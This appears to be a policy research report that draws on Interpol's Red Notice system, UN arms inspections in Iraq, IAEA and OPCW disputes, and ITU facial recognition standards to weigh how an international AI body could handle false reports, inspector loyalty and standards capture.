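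A review team called the Notices and Diffusions Task Force then checks the request. According to INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*, software flags risky requests, and staff consider political events in the country concerned, Interpol's files and outside information, such as whether another state has granted the person refugee status. If they have doubts, they can question the requesting bureau or ask another country why it refused an earlier extradition. Other members cannot see the request until the team approves it. Interpol then publishes the notice and informs all national bureaus.

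Many countries connect their border systems to Interpol's databases, so an officer who scans a wanted person's passport sees an alert. Each member country decides what legal force a Red Notice has. Some police forces will detain a traveller based on a Red Notice alone, while American police need a US warrant. The country that wants the person must make a separate extradition request.

A diffusion is a request that a national bureau sends directly to some or all other members. If it asks for an arrest, the recipients get it by email immediately, with a warning that Interpol has not yet reviewed it. If reviewers reject the diffusion, Interpol has to ask every recipient to correct its records, but by then one of them may have already made the arrest.

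### What Article 3 forbids

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution bars the organization from any political, military, religious or racial activity. Article 2 requires it to work in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A request to arrest someone for criticising a president would clearly fail. Governments more often accuse their opponents of fraud or terrorism, and reviewers must then judge whether the case is mainly political or mainly criminal.

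Disputes between states can also reach Interpol as criminal cases. In August 2026 Türkiye asked for a Red Notice against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the interception of an aid convoy bound for Gaza, according to the law firm Peters & Peters' page *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project* (2026).

People who think Interpol holds improper data about them can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF), an independent body whose decisions bind the organization. McHenry and Kamara (2025), in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*, told members that the Commission decides only whether the data comply with Interpol's rules. It cannot decide guilt, judge a country's whole court system or determine whether either side's facts are true. A government that fabricates a fraud case and documents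 it well therefore has a fair chance of success, especially because Interpol's rules presume that members act in good faith.

### Hasan, al-Araibi, Pestrikov and Browder

Idris Hasan, a Uyghur, left China in 2012 and settled in Turkey. In July 2021, police at Casablanca airport detained him on a Chinese Red Notice while he was travelling to Amsterdam. *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that Interpol cancelled the notice in August, apparently after receiving new information. A Moroccan court still approved his extradition that December. The government never carried it out, but Morocco held him for 43 months. He now lives in Canada. Interpol could cancel its notice within weeks, but it had no power to order Morocco to release him while China still sought his extradition. China says that it follows Interpol's rules.

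Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer from Bahrain, had refugee status in Australia. A Bahraini court had sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for vandalising a police station, although he said he had been playing in a televised match at the time. In November 2018 he flew to Bangkok on his honeymoon, and Thai police arrested him at the airport on a Red Notice that Bahrain had obtained earlier that month. Interpol's policy already barred it from issuing a Red Notice against a refugee at the request of the country he had fled. The Australian federal police, who ran the country's Interpol bureau, had alerted Thailand to his arrival. Australian border officials knew he was a refugee but had not told the federal police. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand kept him in jail until February 2019, when Bahrain dropped its extradition request after an international campaign.

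Russia used a diffusion to pursue the businessman Igor Pestrikov, a major shareholder in a magnesium producer that the Russian state wanted to nationalise. In June 2022 the authorities accused him of helping to misappropriate funds, and he fled to France. He complained to the Commission, which told him seven months later, in April 2024, that it had removed the request. The Commission called the Russian information "formulaic" and the case mostly political, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. By then he had been unable to leave France for nearly two years. Interpol had required its headquarters in Lyon to approve every Russian notice and diffusion since March 2022, so staff there had presumably approved this one.

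A government can keep pursuing someone after Interpol refuses its request. In 2013 Interpol rejected a Russian request for the arrest of Bill Browder, judging it political. Browder, a British financier, had campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials after his tax adviser, Sergei Magnitsky, died in a Moscow jail. Russia kept trying to have Browder arrested, and in May 2018 Spanish police briefly detained him in Madrid, although Interpol had no Red Notice for him.

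### How much the reviewers catch

Interpol issued 27,525 notices of all kinds in 2025, and members sent 30,015 diffusions, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026). The table shows what the reviewers and the Commission did in 2024. Its figures come from the Commission's speech, Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*, and *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024*, a summary of Interpol data by the law firm NGM.

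| 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Red Notices issued | 15,548 |
| Notices and diffusions refused or cancelled | 2,462 |
| Refusals and cancellations under Article 3 (political and similar matters) | 194 |
| Refusals and cancellations under Article 2 (human rights) | 111 |
| Refusals and cancellations for other reasons | 2,157 |
| Admissible requests to the Commission | 2,586 |
| Requests the Commission completed | 2,717 |

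Refusals and cancellations rose 54% from 2023, but only about 8% of them were based on Article 3. Most had other causes, such as missing information or an uncooperative bureau. These totals don't show whether governments file few political requests or reviewers recognise few of them.

The Commission's decisions give some idea of what the reviewers miss. In about 60% of the deletion requests it decided in 2024, the Commission found that the data broke the rules. The share of cases in which the data complied rose from 26% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Grossman Young's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF*. McHenry attributed part of the improvement to national bureaus that had started answering the Commission's questions. In the harder cases, which the Commission decided at its full sessions, the data complied 65% of the time. These percentages don't apply to Red Notices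 in general, because people with strong cases and money for a lawyer are more likely to complain.

Better evidence came in January 2026, when the French investigative outlet Disclose and the BBC published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol files. About 86,000 Red Notices were in circulation and fewer than 10% were public, according to Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*. In September 2024 Russia had the most, with 4,817 Red Notices and 5,240 wanted-person diffusions. Tajikistan ranked third, China seventh and Turkey ninth. The Commission reviewed 194 files linked to Russia in 2024 and found that close to half broke the rules.

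The BBC also found that Interpol still approved about 90% of Russian requests after tightening its checks in 2022. Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper* overstates the case when it calls the gap between this approval rate and the Commission's later removals the clearest available measure of the system's errors. 194 files amount to only about 2% of the Russian requests in circulation, and the people who complained were not a random sample. Still, a low number of complaints isn't reassuring, because many people learn of a Red Notice only when an officer stops them.

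The task force has 45 staff, according to Freedom House figures reported by Red Notice Monitor. Interpol issued about 345 Red Notices per staff member in 2024, not counting rejected requests, diffusions and the review of old notices. Someone checking more than one case every working day can look for missing documents and search the news, but can't investigate a company's accounts in Moscow.

One of the review team's coordinators told INTERPOL in an interview that the team works in regional groups and that some reviewers are police officers on secondment from member countries. A disloyal officer could in principle help a request from their own country pass review. Disclose's account of the leak describes the departments that check requests as overwhelmed, and overwork would produce many of the same mistakes without any disloyalty.

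### What an Interpol president can do

The fiercest public arguments about Interpol have been over its presidency, although the president has little to do with Red Notices. Members elect the president by secret ballot for a four-year term. The president is part-time and unpaid, and chairs the annual General Assembly and a 13-member Executive Committee. The secretary general, who works full-time and serves a five-year term, appoints the staff and runs the secretariat, which includes the task force.

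A president cannot order reviewers to publish or cancel a notice. But the Executive Committee must approve any long-term suspension of a member's right to file requests, and it receives confidential memos about members that abuse the system. A president who wanted to protect a government could therefore try to steer the committee away from punishing it, but would have only one of the committee's 13 votes.

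China's vice-minister of public security, Meng Hongwei, became president of Interpol in November 2016, and human rights groups feared that this would make it easier for Beijing to pursue exiles. In February 2018, Interpol deleted a long-standing Chinese Red Notice against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur leader in Germany. That September, Meng disappeared on a trip to China. Interpol received a resignation letter in October, and in 2020 a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. His wife said the case was political. The deletion of Isa's notice during Meng's presidency suggests that he had little power over Interpol's files, although China plainly had power over him.

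Alexander Prokopchuk, a Russian interior ministry general and Interpol vice-president, was the favourite to replace him. American senators and exiled Russians campaigned against him, and Ukraine and Lithuania threatened to leave Interpol if he won. In November 2018 members chose Kim Jong-yang of South Korea, whom the United States supported. Prokopchuk remained a vice-president, so a Russian still sat on the committee that handles suspensions.

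Ahmed Naser al-Raisi, inspector general of the United Arab Emirates' interior ministry, won the presidency in November 2021 despite a similar campaign. Two British men, Matthew Hedges and Ali Issa Ahmad, said that guards had tortured them in Emirati custody and that al-Raisi was responsible. They filed complaints in France, where investigators opened an inquiry the next year. The UAE denied the accusations, and al-Raisi served his full term. Interpol promises to respect human rights, and it clearly harmed itself by electing him while such complaints were open, whether or not he interfered with its notices.

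Interpol's members elected Lucas Philippe, a French police official, as president in Marrakech in November 2025. He presided over the next assembly, in Hong Kong, alongside Secretary General Valdecy Urquiza of Brazil, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026).

Holding the presidency does not seem to determine which governments use Red Notices most. Russia's candidate lost the 2018 election, and Russia still had the most in circulation six years later. Tajikistan, which has never held the post, had close to 3,500, according to Disclose's *Interpol Files* (2026). Elections to the Commission get less attention but could matter more to exiles, since its seven members can overrule the secretariat. All seven seats were up for election in 2026, and McHenry had urged governments to nominate people who were impartial and independent of outside influence.

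### Reforms and what they left open

Interpol has tightened its checks considerably since 2015. It adopted the refugee policy that year, created the task force in 2016, and gave the Commission a new statute in 2017. In 2024 members voted to give the Commission more money after outside consultants agreed it badly needed staff. Four new employees had arrived by October 2025. The Commission is supposed to decide deletion requests within nine months, but McHenry expected delays in 2025 to be even worse than in 2024.

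Mistaken notices can also remain in the system after a successful challenge. In Croatia in 2022, Aysoltan Niyazova, a member of the Russian protest group Pussy Riot, contested a Red Notice from Turkmenistan. Border guards detained her again between Poland and Lithuania in September 2025, apparently because nobody had deleted the notice. Interpol invalidated it in February 2026, 24 years after it was first issued, according to Red Notice Monitor. Democracies occasionally misuse the system too. Japan's notice against the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson lasted 13 years, and Greenland imprisoned him for five months in 2024 because of it.

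The restrictions on Russia had mixed results. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Interpol required headquarters to approve Russia's notices and diffusions rather than suspending Russia. Three months later it extended the measures to Russia's police emails. Between January and April 2024 the secretariat blocked 14 Russian requests, seven of them against judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin's arrest. But while the restrictions were in force, Russia's bureau asked Turkey's for information about Gleb Karakulov, a defector from Putin's security service, and got it. An internal Interpol memo of January 2025 described "flagrant violations" by Russia. Disclose reports that Interpol has since eased the restrictions.

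Interpol does not confirm which countries are under such measures. A spokesperson told Tatlow that publicity could damage police cooperation and politicise the process. This concern has some merit, since a government that felt humiliated might stop sharing information about real murderers. But without figures for each country, outsiders can't tell whether Interpol treats powerful members more leniently. Leaked documents show that six countries were under close monitoring in April 2025. Turkey had not faced any such measure, although a memo that January noted that Turkey's files broke the rules at a higher rate than those of most countries.

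Governments have also moved to channels with weaker checks. In August 2024 Albanian or Greek border police stopped Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, because Belarus had listed her car in Interpol's database of stolen vehicles. Interpol removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from the database nearly two months after this tactic became known.

The largest gap in oversight is direct messages between national bureaus, which number tens of millions a year. Under rule changes that members adopted in 2024 and 2025, the secretariat and the Commission may normally read messages that the secretariat didn't receive only if they have permission or become aware of a possible violation. EJIL: Talk! points out that a government whose Red Notice Interpol has just refused could message other police forces the next day to ask for the same arrest, and the target would probably never know. Police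 have a legitimate interest in keeping ordinary messages confidential, but under this rule oversight depends on somebody reporting the abuse.

In Hong Kong, Interpol's members voted unanimously to make permanent the Silver Notice, which helps police trace criminals' assets across borders. Ben Keith, a British barrister who challenges Interpol notices, told Tatlow that it had fewer checks than a Red Notice and could lead banks to freeze a dissident's accounts for months or years. Keith and many other critics represent people with cases against Interpol, so they see the failures more often than the successful arrests. But the leaked memos support much of their criticism about the lack of checks.

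### False alarms about AI

An international AI body might circulate its members' reports of dangerous models, stolen model files or accidents at labs. If other governments responded by blocking a model or delaying a shipment of chips, a state could use a false report to damage a rival's frontier lab. This could happen under any voting rule, even with an impartial director, if the body didn't check reports well before passing them on. A vaguer report might work better, because reviewers would have less to disprove.

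Checking takes time, and a real emergency might not allow any. Interpol's diffusions have the same problem, and a warning label did not always prevent harm. An urgent alert could go out unverified but expire after a few days unless the body's own staff confirmed it. In the meantime, members could watch for signs of the danger but not impose lasting restrictions on the accused lab. The lab and its government should also see the report quickly. Interpol often can't give the accused such notice because a real fugitive would flee.

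If a member reports that an AI model gives working instructions for a cyberattack, engineers can try to reproduce the result, whereas Interpol's reviewers can't retry a fraud case. For a closed model, the engineers would need the lab's help, and a lab with something to hide could call every report political. The body would then need enough technical staff to test claims itself, and it could check reports more strictly if they came from states with a record of false ones. It should apply that rule to the United States and China as readily as to small members. Interpol's secrecy makes it impossible to verify whether Interpol treats its own members this evenly.

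## Nationality and loyalty of arms inspectors

Arms inspectors enter a country's factories and military bases, so a disloyal inspector can pass far more information to their own government than an official who checks documents in an office. The best evidence for the objection that international staff may serve their own governments comes from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998. American intelligence agencies used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and the UN then replaced it with a body that employed its inspectors directly.

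### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It had no approved budget at first, so governments lent it almost all its staff, kept paying them, and supplied equipment and transport. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, many countries offered their best experts in the early years, and the first team was in Iraq within two months. But depending on a few governments also made UNSCOM look as if it was under American influence.

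The eavesdropping began as UNSCOM's own project. The Iraqi units that hid weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, proposed that Israeli intelligence supply radio scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, approved the plan in 1996, and the inspectors' recordings went to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Ekeus said he told Security Council members in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, by Klevnas, reproduces the Washington Post story of 8 January 1999 that reported these details.

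In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), its eavesdropping service. Only UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy could see the results. The NSA supplied partial transcripts instead of the complete ones Israel had supplied. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. UNSCOM couldn't check this, and its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and inspect the raw material.

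When the first press reports appeared on 6 January 1999, Secretary-General Kofi Annan's spokesman denied that Annan was convinced of the spying, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999). American officials, who had denied using such intelligence for their own purposes, confirmed the radio operation within two days. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, they argued that UN resolutions had asked governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for having the same people guard its weapons and its leader.

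That defence doesn't cover a separate operation that the Washington Post reported in March. UNSCOM had video cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to its Baghdad office. They also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi military commanders, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. The Post's story relied on unnamed officials and documents. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts that Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing about the operation, and that the White House and State Department would not comment directly on the report. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

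Iraq's complaint that UNSCOM was a cover for spying was therefore partly right. If the March report is accurate, the technicians who hid the antennas did exactly what the objection describes, using an international post to work for their own government. Some other claims have weaker support. Ritter wrote that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised the coup, but he did not prove all his allegations.

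The spying also doesn't show that UNSCOM's findings about weapons were false. *Iraq*, a briefing for the US Congress (Squassoni, 2003), reports that inspectors destroyed 38,500 munitions and 480,000 litres of chemical agents. They also found enough evidence of a secret biological weapons programme to make Iraq admit to it. Iraq had its own reasons to want the inspectors gone, and it had stopped their work in the autumn of 1998, before the revelations. But the scandal made it much harder to argue that UNSCOM should return.

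### Inspectors on the UN payroll

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council voted 11 to 0, with 4 abstentions, to replace UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), according to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)*. Russia, China and France were among those abstaining. The resolution put UNMOVIC's staff under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bans them from taking instructions from governments. Negotiators also removed a clause that would have explicitly allowed UNMOVIC to hire UNSCOM's staff, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM; Paves Way for Inspections, Sanctions Relief*.

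Hans Blix, the Swedish former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), led UNMOVIC. Under his plan, published by the United Nations (2000), the UN would pay the staff, and governments could pay for experts only in special circumstances. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment. Blix promised that intelligence would flow only from governments to inspectors. According to the United Nations, a panel of experts had recommended this rule in 1999, along with a ban on using the inspections for any other purpose.

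The change deprived UNMOVIC of a lot of experience. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. When inspections resumed in November 2002, 75% of the roughly 270 inspectors had never been to Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*. They had at least five weeks of training, but one former UNSCOM inspector said it had taken him five or six visits to begin to grasp the scale of Iraq's programmes. Few people had practical experience of making chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and those who did came from very few countries. Squassoni also reports concern that the best specialists would not give up seniority and benefits at home for a short UN contract.

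Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz, who monitored Iraq's weapons for an American research group, predicted in *Why Iraq Will Defeat Arms Inspectors* (The New York Times, 2002) that the one-way rule would remove intelligence agencies' main incentive to share anything useful. The inspectors did complain early on that the United States was not giving them information they could act on. Trevor Findlay, a verification specialist, offers a different explanation in *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (Arms Control Association). He says the United States had no reliable information about hidden weapons to give, because Iraq no longer had them.

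The gain in trust is hard to measure. Iraq never denied UNMOVIC access to a site in 731 inspections, whereas it had often obstructed UNSCOM. But American and British forces were gathering nearby, which probably influenced Iraq more than who paid the inspectors. In its own review, UNMOVIC said its inspectors came from so many countries that Iraq could not accuse every team of a hidden agenda.

UNMOVIC's findings are better evidence of independence. According to press reports, its inspectors included 27 Americans and 13 Britons, whose governments both insisted that Iraq held banned weapons. UNMOVIC found no undeclared weapons of mass destruction and credibly refuted American claims about mobile biological laboratories. But it did not clear Iraq, since Blix still had about 100 unanswered questions when the inspectors withdrew in March 2003. After the invasion, an American-led team searched for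 more than six times as long and did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions. American critics had called Blix too timid and too trusting of Iraq, but he was closer to the truth than they were about whether it had banned weapons.

Arms inspectors bring national habits of thought to their work for the UN. Jonathan Tucker, an American who served with UNSCOM in 1995, recalled that French and Russian inspectors tended to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt, while Americans and Britons were much more sceptical. Such differences could affect a report even if no inspector was disloyal. Mixed teams help because a colleague with different assumptions may notice what the others missed.

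### The right to refuse an inspector

The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, lets a state reject the inspectors it proposes to send. Under the IAEA's rules on inspectors, the director general proposes an inspector and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If the state refuses, or objects at any later time, the director general must propose someone else. Under the IAEA's model agreement for inspections, the director general can refer repeated refusals that impede inspections to the Board of Governors.

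This lets a government exclude someone it suspects of spying without having to prove it, which would often be impossible, but it also lets the government exclude someone because they are good at the job.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors at once. DW reported that Iranian media and a Western diplomat put the number at eight. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, objected in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He called the step disproportionate but conceded that the agreement with Iran formally permitted it.

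Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that 127 approved inspectors remained and that those he had removed had not visited for several years, according to Iran Daily's *IAEA inspectors expelled over their countries’ hostile stances*. If eight inspectors lost their approval, they made up only about 6% of the approved list. That is consistent with Grossi's figure if few of the others knew much about enrichment. The number of inspectors removed is a poor measure of the damage because it doesn't account for their expertise.

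Eslami gave the inspectors' nationality as his reason, saying they came from three European countries that "often displayed hostile political behaviors" (Rudaw, 2023). He also accused them of having political agendas of their own, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. But a government's hostility is not evidence of how an inspector has behaved. Iran made a more specific complaint in 2010, when it rejected two inspectors for what it called incorrect reporting on its programme. Grossi's predecessor, Yukiya Amano, defended their professionalism and impartiality, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010).

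### Iran's charges against the Agency in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). Grossi had warned that week that inspectors could not determine whether Iran's programme was entirely peaceful. Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment plant, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the bombing.

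Iranian officials accused Grossi of preparing the ground for the attack with a biased report. Iranian media also accused the Agency of giving Israel confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists. Under a new law, Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency in early July, and the inspectors left the country.

Grossi denied that his report had caused the war and said that its contents were not new. During the fighting, he had told CNN that the Agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. An official trying to justify the bombing would have had good reason not to say so. The charge of leaking is harder to assess. Iran's media cited documents that they said Iranian agents had taken from Israel, and outsiders could not check where the documents came from or who had supplied the names. UNSCOM's history makes such a leak plausible, but it isn't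 evidence that the IAEA's staff did the same 30 years later.

The charge of bias also confuses the inspectors with the governments on the Board. The inspectors reported what they could and could not verify, and the governments decided to call the findings a breach and chose when to vote. The Board's resolution praised the staff's independence (IAEA 2025), but this was unlikely to reassure Iran, because the praise came from governments that had just voted against it.

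In November 2025, after the Board passed another resolution, Iran cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand a full account of Iran's enriched uranium (ExchangeMonitor, 2026, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure*). In September it reported Iran to the Security Council. China, Russia and Niger voted no, eight states abstained and one could not vote because it had not paid its dues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which leaves 23 in favour. Iran's ambassador said the resolution had ruined confidence in the Agency's impartiality. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed it, but they have only four of the Board's 35 votes.

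### The chemical weapons agency

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty banning these weapons. Its first major dispute came in 2002, when the United States, its most powerful member and the source of 22% of its budget, campaigned for almost three months to remove the director-general, José Bustani of Brazil. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, since OPCW inspections there might have weakened the case for war.

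On 22 April the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, according to Brugger (2002). The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast and won 87%, but slightly fewer than half of the 98 states that took part voted for it. Many European countries backed the United States, while Brazil, China, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted against.

Bustani complained to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal set aside his dismissal, according to the case note *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT*, but he did not get his job back. The ruling didn't settle whether he had managed the OPCW well, but it supports his complaint that the members had no right to remove him as they did. Rules like Article 100 do much less to protect officials' independence if a large contributor can have an official dismissed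 partway through a term.

Russia became the main critic after the war in Syria began. In November 2017 Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had named those responsible for chemical attacks. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the agency's own staff name the attackers. Russia objected that this was the job of the Security Council, where it has a veto. In April 2020 the new OPCW team submitted its first report, which blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. The director-general, Fernando Arias, announced the report in OPCW's *Director-General's Statement on the First Report* (2020).

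The most damaging dispute concerned Douma, a town near Damascus where an attack killed 43 people on 7 April 2018. OPCW investigators concluded in March 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine there. Two months later, an internal engineering assessment appeared on the website of a group sceptical of the official account, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). Its author, whom the agency calls Inspector A, thought it more likely that someone had placed two gas cylinders at the scene by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack.

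More leaks followed. Supporters of the dissenting inspectors accused managers of systematically suppressing debate, and defenders of the Syrian government concluded that the United States had manipulated the reports. Al-Bab (2019), a website on Middle Eastern politics, found that the documents showed real disagreement among investigators. Arias said that such arguments were a normal part of the work. An outside inquiry found that two former officials had deliberately breached confidentiality, but this doesn't show that they were wrong about the gas cylinders.

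In 2021 a group that included Bustani asked the OPCW for more transparency about Douma, in a statement publicised in the Courage Foundation's *Leading International Voices and Chemical Weapons Experts Call for Accountability and Transparency*. In 2023 the OPCW team that names perpetrators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian government had carried out the attack, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. The leaks support the charge that some inspectors thought managers had ignored them, but they don't show that the United States wrote the conclusions.

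Russia had also tried to spy on the agency. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car parked next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The agency was then dealing with Douma and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. The Netherlands expelled the men and in October made the case public. Russia denied the accusation. The operation did not depend on OPCW staff, so better hiring would not have prevented it.

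### Inspectors inside AI labs

An AI inspector could do more damage than the technicians in Baghdad. The American antennas picked up information about Iraq's army, but an inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would have the model itself, which anyone with the file and enough computers could run. The UN could dismiss an inspector it employed, but that would not get the file back, so limits on what inspectors can see matter at least as much as who employs them.

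The hidden antennas also show that equipment can be used for spying even when the inspectors are honest. Monitoring devices in a data center would be an obvious place to hide a channel to an intelligence agency. An AI body should therefore buy and maintain its own devices, and let engineers from rival states examine them before installation. It should accept tips from intelligence agencies about undeclared data centers but give them no information in return. Some agencies would share less as a result, but labs would hardly cooperate at all if they expected their secrets to reach the NSA or its Chinese counterpart.

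Companies create a loyalty problem that UNSCOM did not have. Terence Taylor, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, argued in *Building on the Experience* (2004) that an inspection body should keep a small permanent staff to preserve institutional memory and regularly replace its scientific experts so that its expertise stays current. He was thinking mainly of fields such as biotechnology, and his argument is stronger for AI, which changes even faster. But an expert who leaves after a year may go to a frontier lab, having just seen how its competitors train their models. Even someone who was fully loyal to the UN while employed there could be very valuable to the next employer.

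The United States would probably object to Chinese inspectors in its labs, and China to American ones. A right to refuse individual inspectors would make inspections easier to accept, but Iran's example shows how a state could use it to remove the few people who understand the most sensitive work. The treaty could limit the number of refusals each year and suspend an inspection deadline, with the state paying the cost, until the inspection body found a replacement with equal skills. A government that refused a whole nationality would have to say so publicly.

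Inspectors will also disagree about AI models, since one expert may see a test result as evidence of a dangerous ability while another sees a fluke. The OPCW's managers had to defend their handling of the Douma dissent after somebody else published it. An AI body could attach signed minority opinions to its reports, with trade secrets removed, so that governments would learn about a disagreement from the inspectors.

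## Chinese leadership of UN technical agencies and AI standards

Technical agencies also make rules for AI, mostly by writing standards, which are agreed specifications that let different companies' products work together or let buyers compare them. The Trump administration criticized how international bodies were doing this work in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

The text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) names the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. It objects to burdensome rules, vague "codes of conduct" and AI efforts that "have been influenced by Chinese companies" trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The last objection can hardly apply to the G7 or the OECD, which China has not joined. It is also much weaker than a claim that Chinese companies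 have captured these bodies, since a company can try to shape a standard and fail.

The administration responded by telling the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* contrasts this interest in the ITU with the withdrawal from UNESCO, and notes that ITU groups have published more than 150 standards related to AI.

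### How the ITU makes a standard

The ITU, founded in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals, now has 194 member states. Roughly 900 companies, technical groups and universities also take part (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). Its treaty rules on radio frequencies bind governments, but its technical standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

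Study groups draft the standards. Each divides its field among small working groups, called "Questions", on subjects such as video surveillance. A member submits a written contribution proposing a standard, and if the others agree to start work, volunteer editors prepare a draft and revise it as more contributions arrive. The members then look for consensus and almost never vote.

The ITU can approve a text in two ways. A purely technical text goes out for a few weeks of comment, and the ITU approves it if nobody raises a serious problem. For a text that affects regulation or policy, the ITU must consult governments first, and a single government at the final meeting can block it.

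Few people need to attend for many standards to pass. In June and July 2020, the study group on multimedia held a two-week online meeting with 217 registered participants, who moved 32 standards to the final stage of approval and started work on 26 more, according to the ITU (2020). Its surveillance group had only 14 contributions to consider. The surveillance group had nine contributions at a meeting in January 2022, and its chairs came from China Telecom, a state-owned company, and a Beijing university, according to the ITU (2022). A company that pays several engineers to attend every meeting can write most of a standard if its competitors don't care about it.

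Developing countries have several reasons to copy ITU standards into law. The standards are free to download, and under World Trade Organization rules, members must base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Many ministries also lack the staff to write their own. In the Financial Times article *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, Richard Wingfield, a lawyer at the human rights group Global Partners Digital, said African states "tend to go along" with what China and the ITU propose because of this lack of staff. This was an expert's impression, and a count of national laws that cite ITU surveillance standards would be stronger evidence.

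### The facial recognition draft

The Financial Times report of December 2019, based on leaked documents, is the main source for the Action Plan's charge. ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The United States had put Dahua on a trade blacklist that year over abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

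The facial recognition draft called for a database of people's features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. Suggested uses included police checks of people in public places and comparisons of a country's list of fugitives with the local population. Human rights lawyers objected that the draft presented policy as a technical specification. They had a good case, because cameras from different makers can work together without recording race.

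The companies expected to finish the draft by the end of 2019 and get it approved quickly. Instead, the ITU moved it to the slower approval route in March 2020, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*. This gave every government a chance to stop it. That June, the United States and Canada jointly submitted a "proposed way forward", listed under the draft's code name as ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2020), and Britain submitted its own proposals. The surveillance group did not reach consensus.

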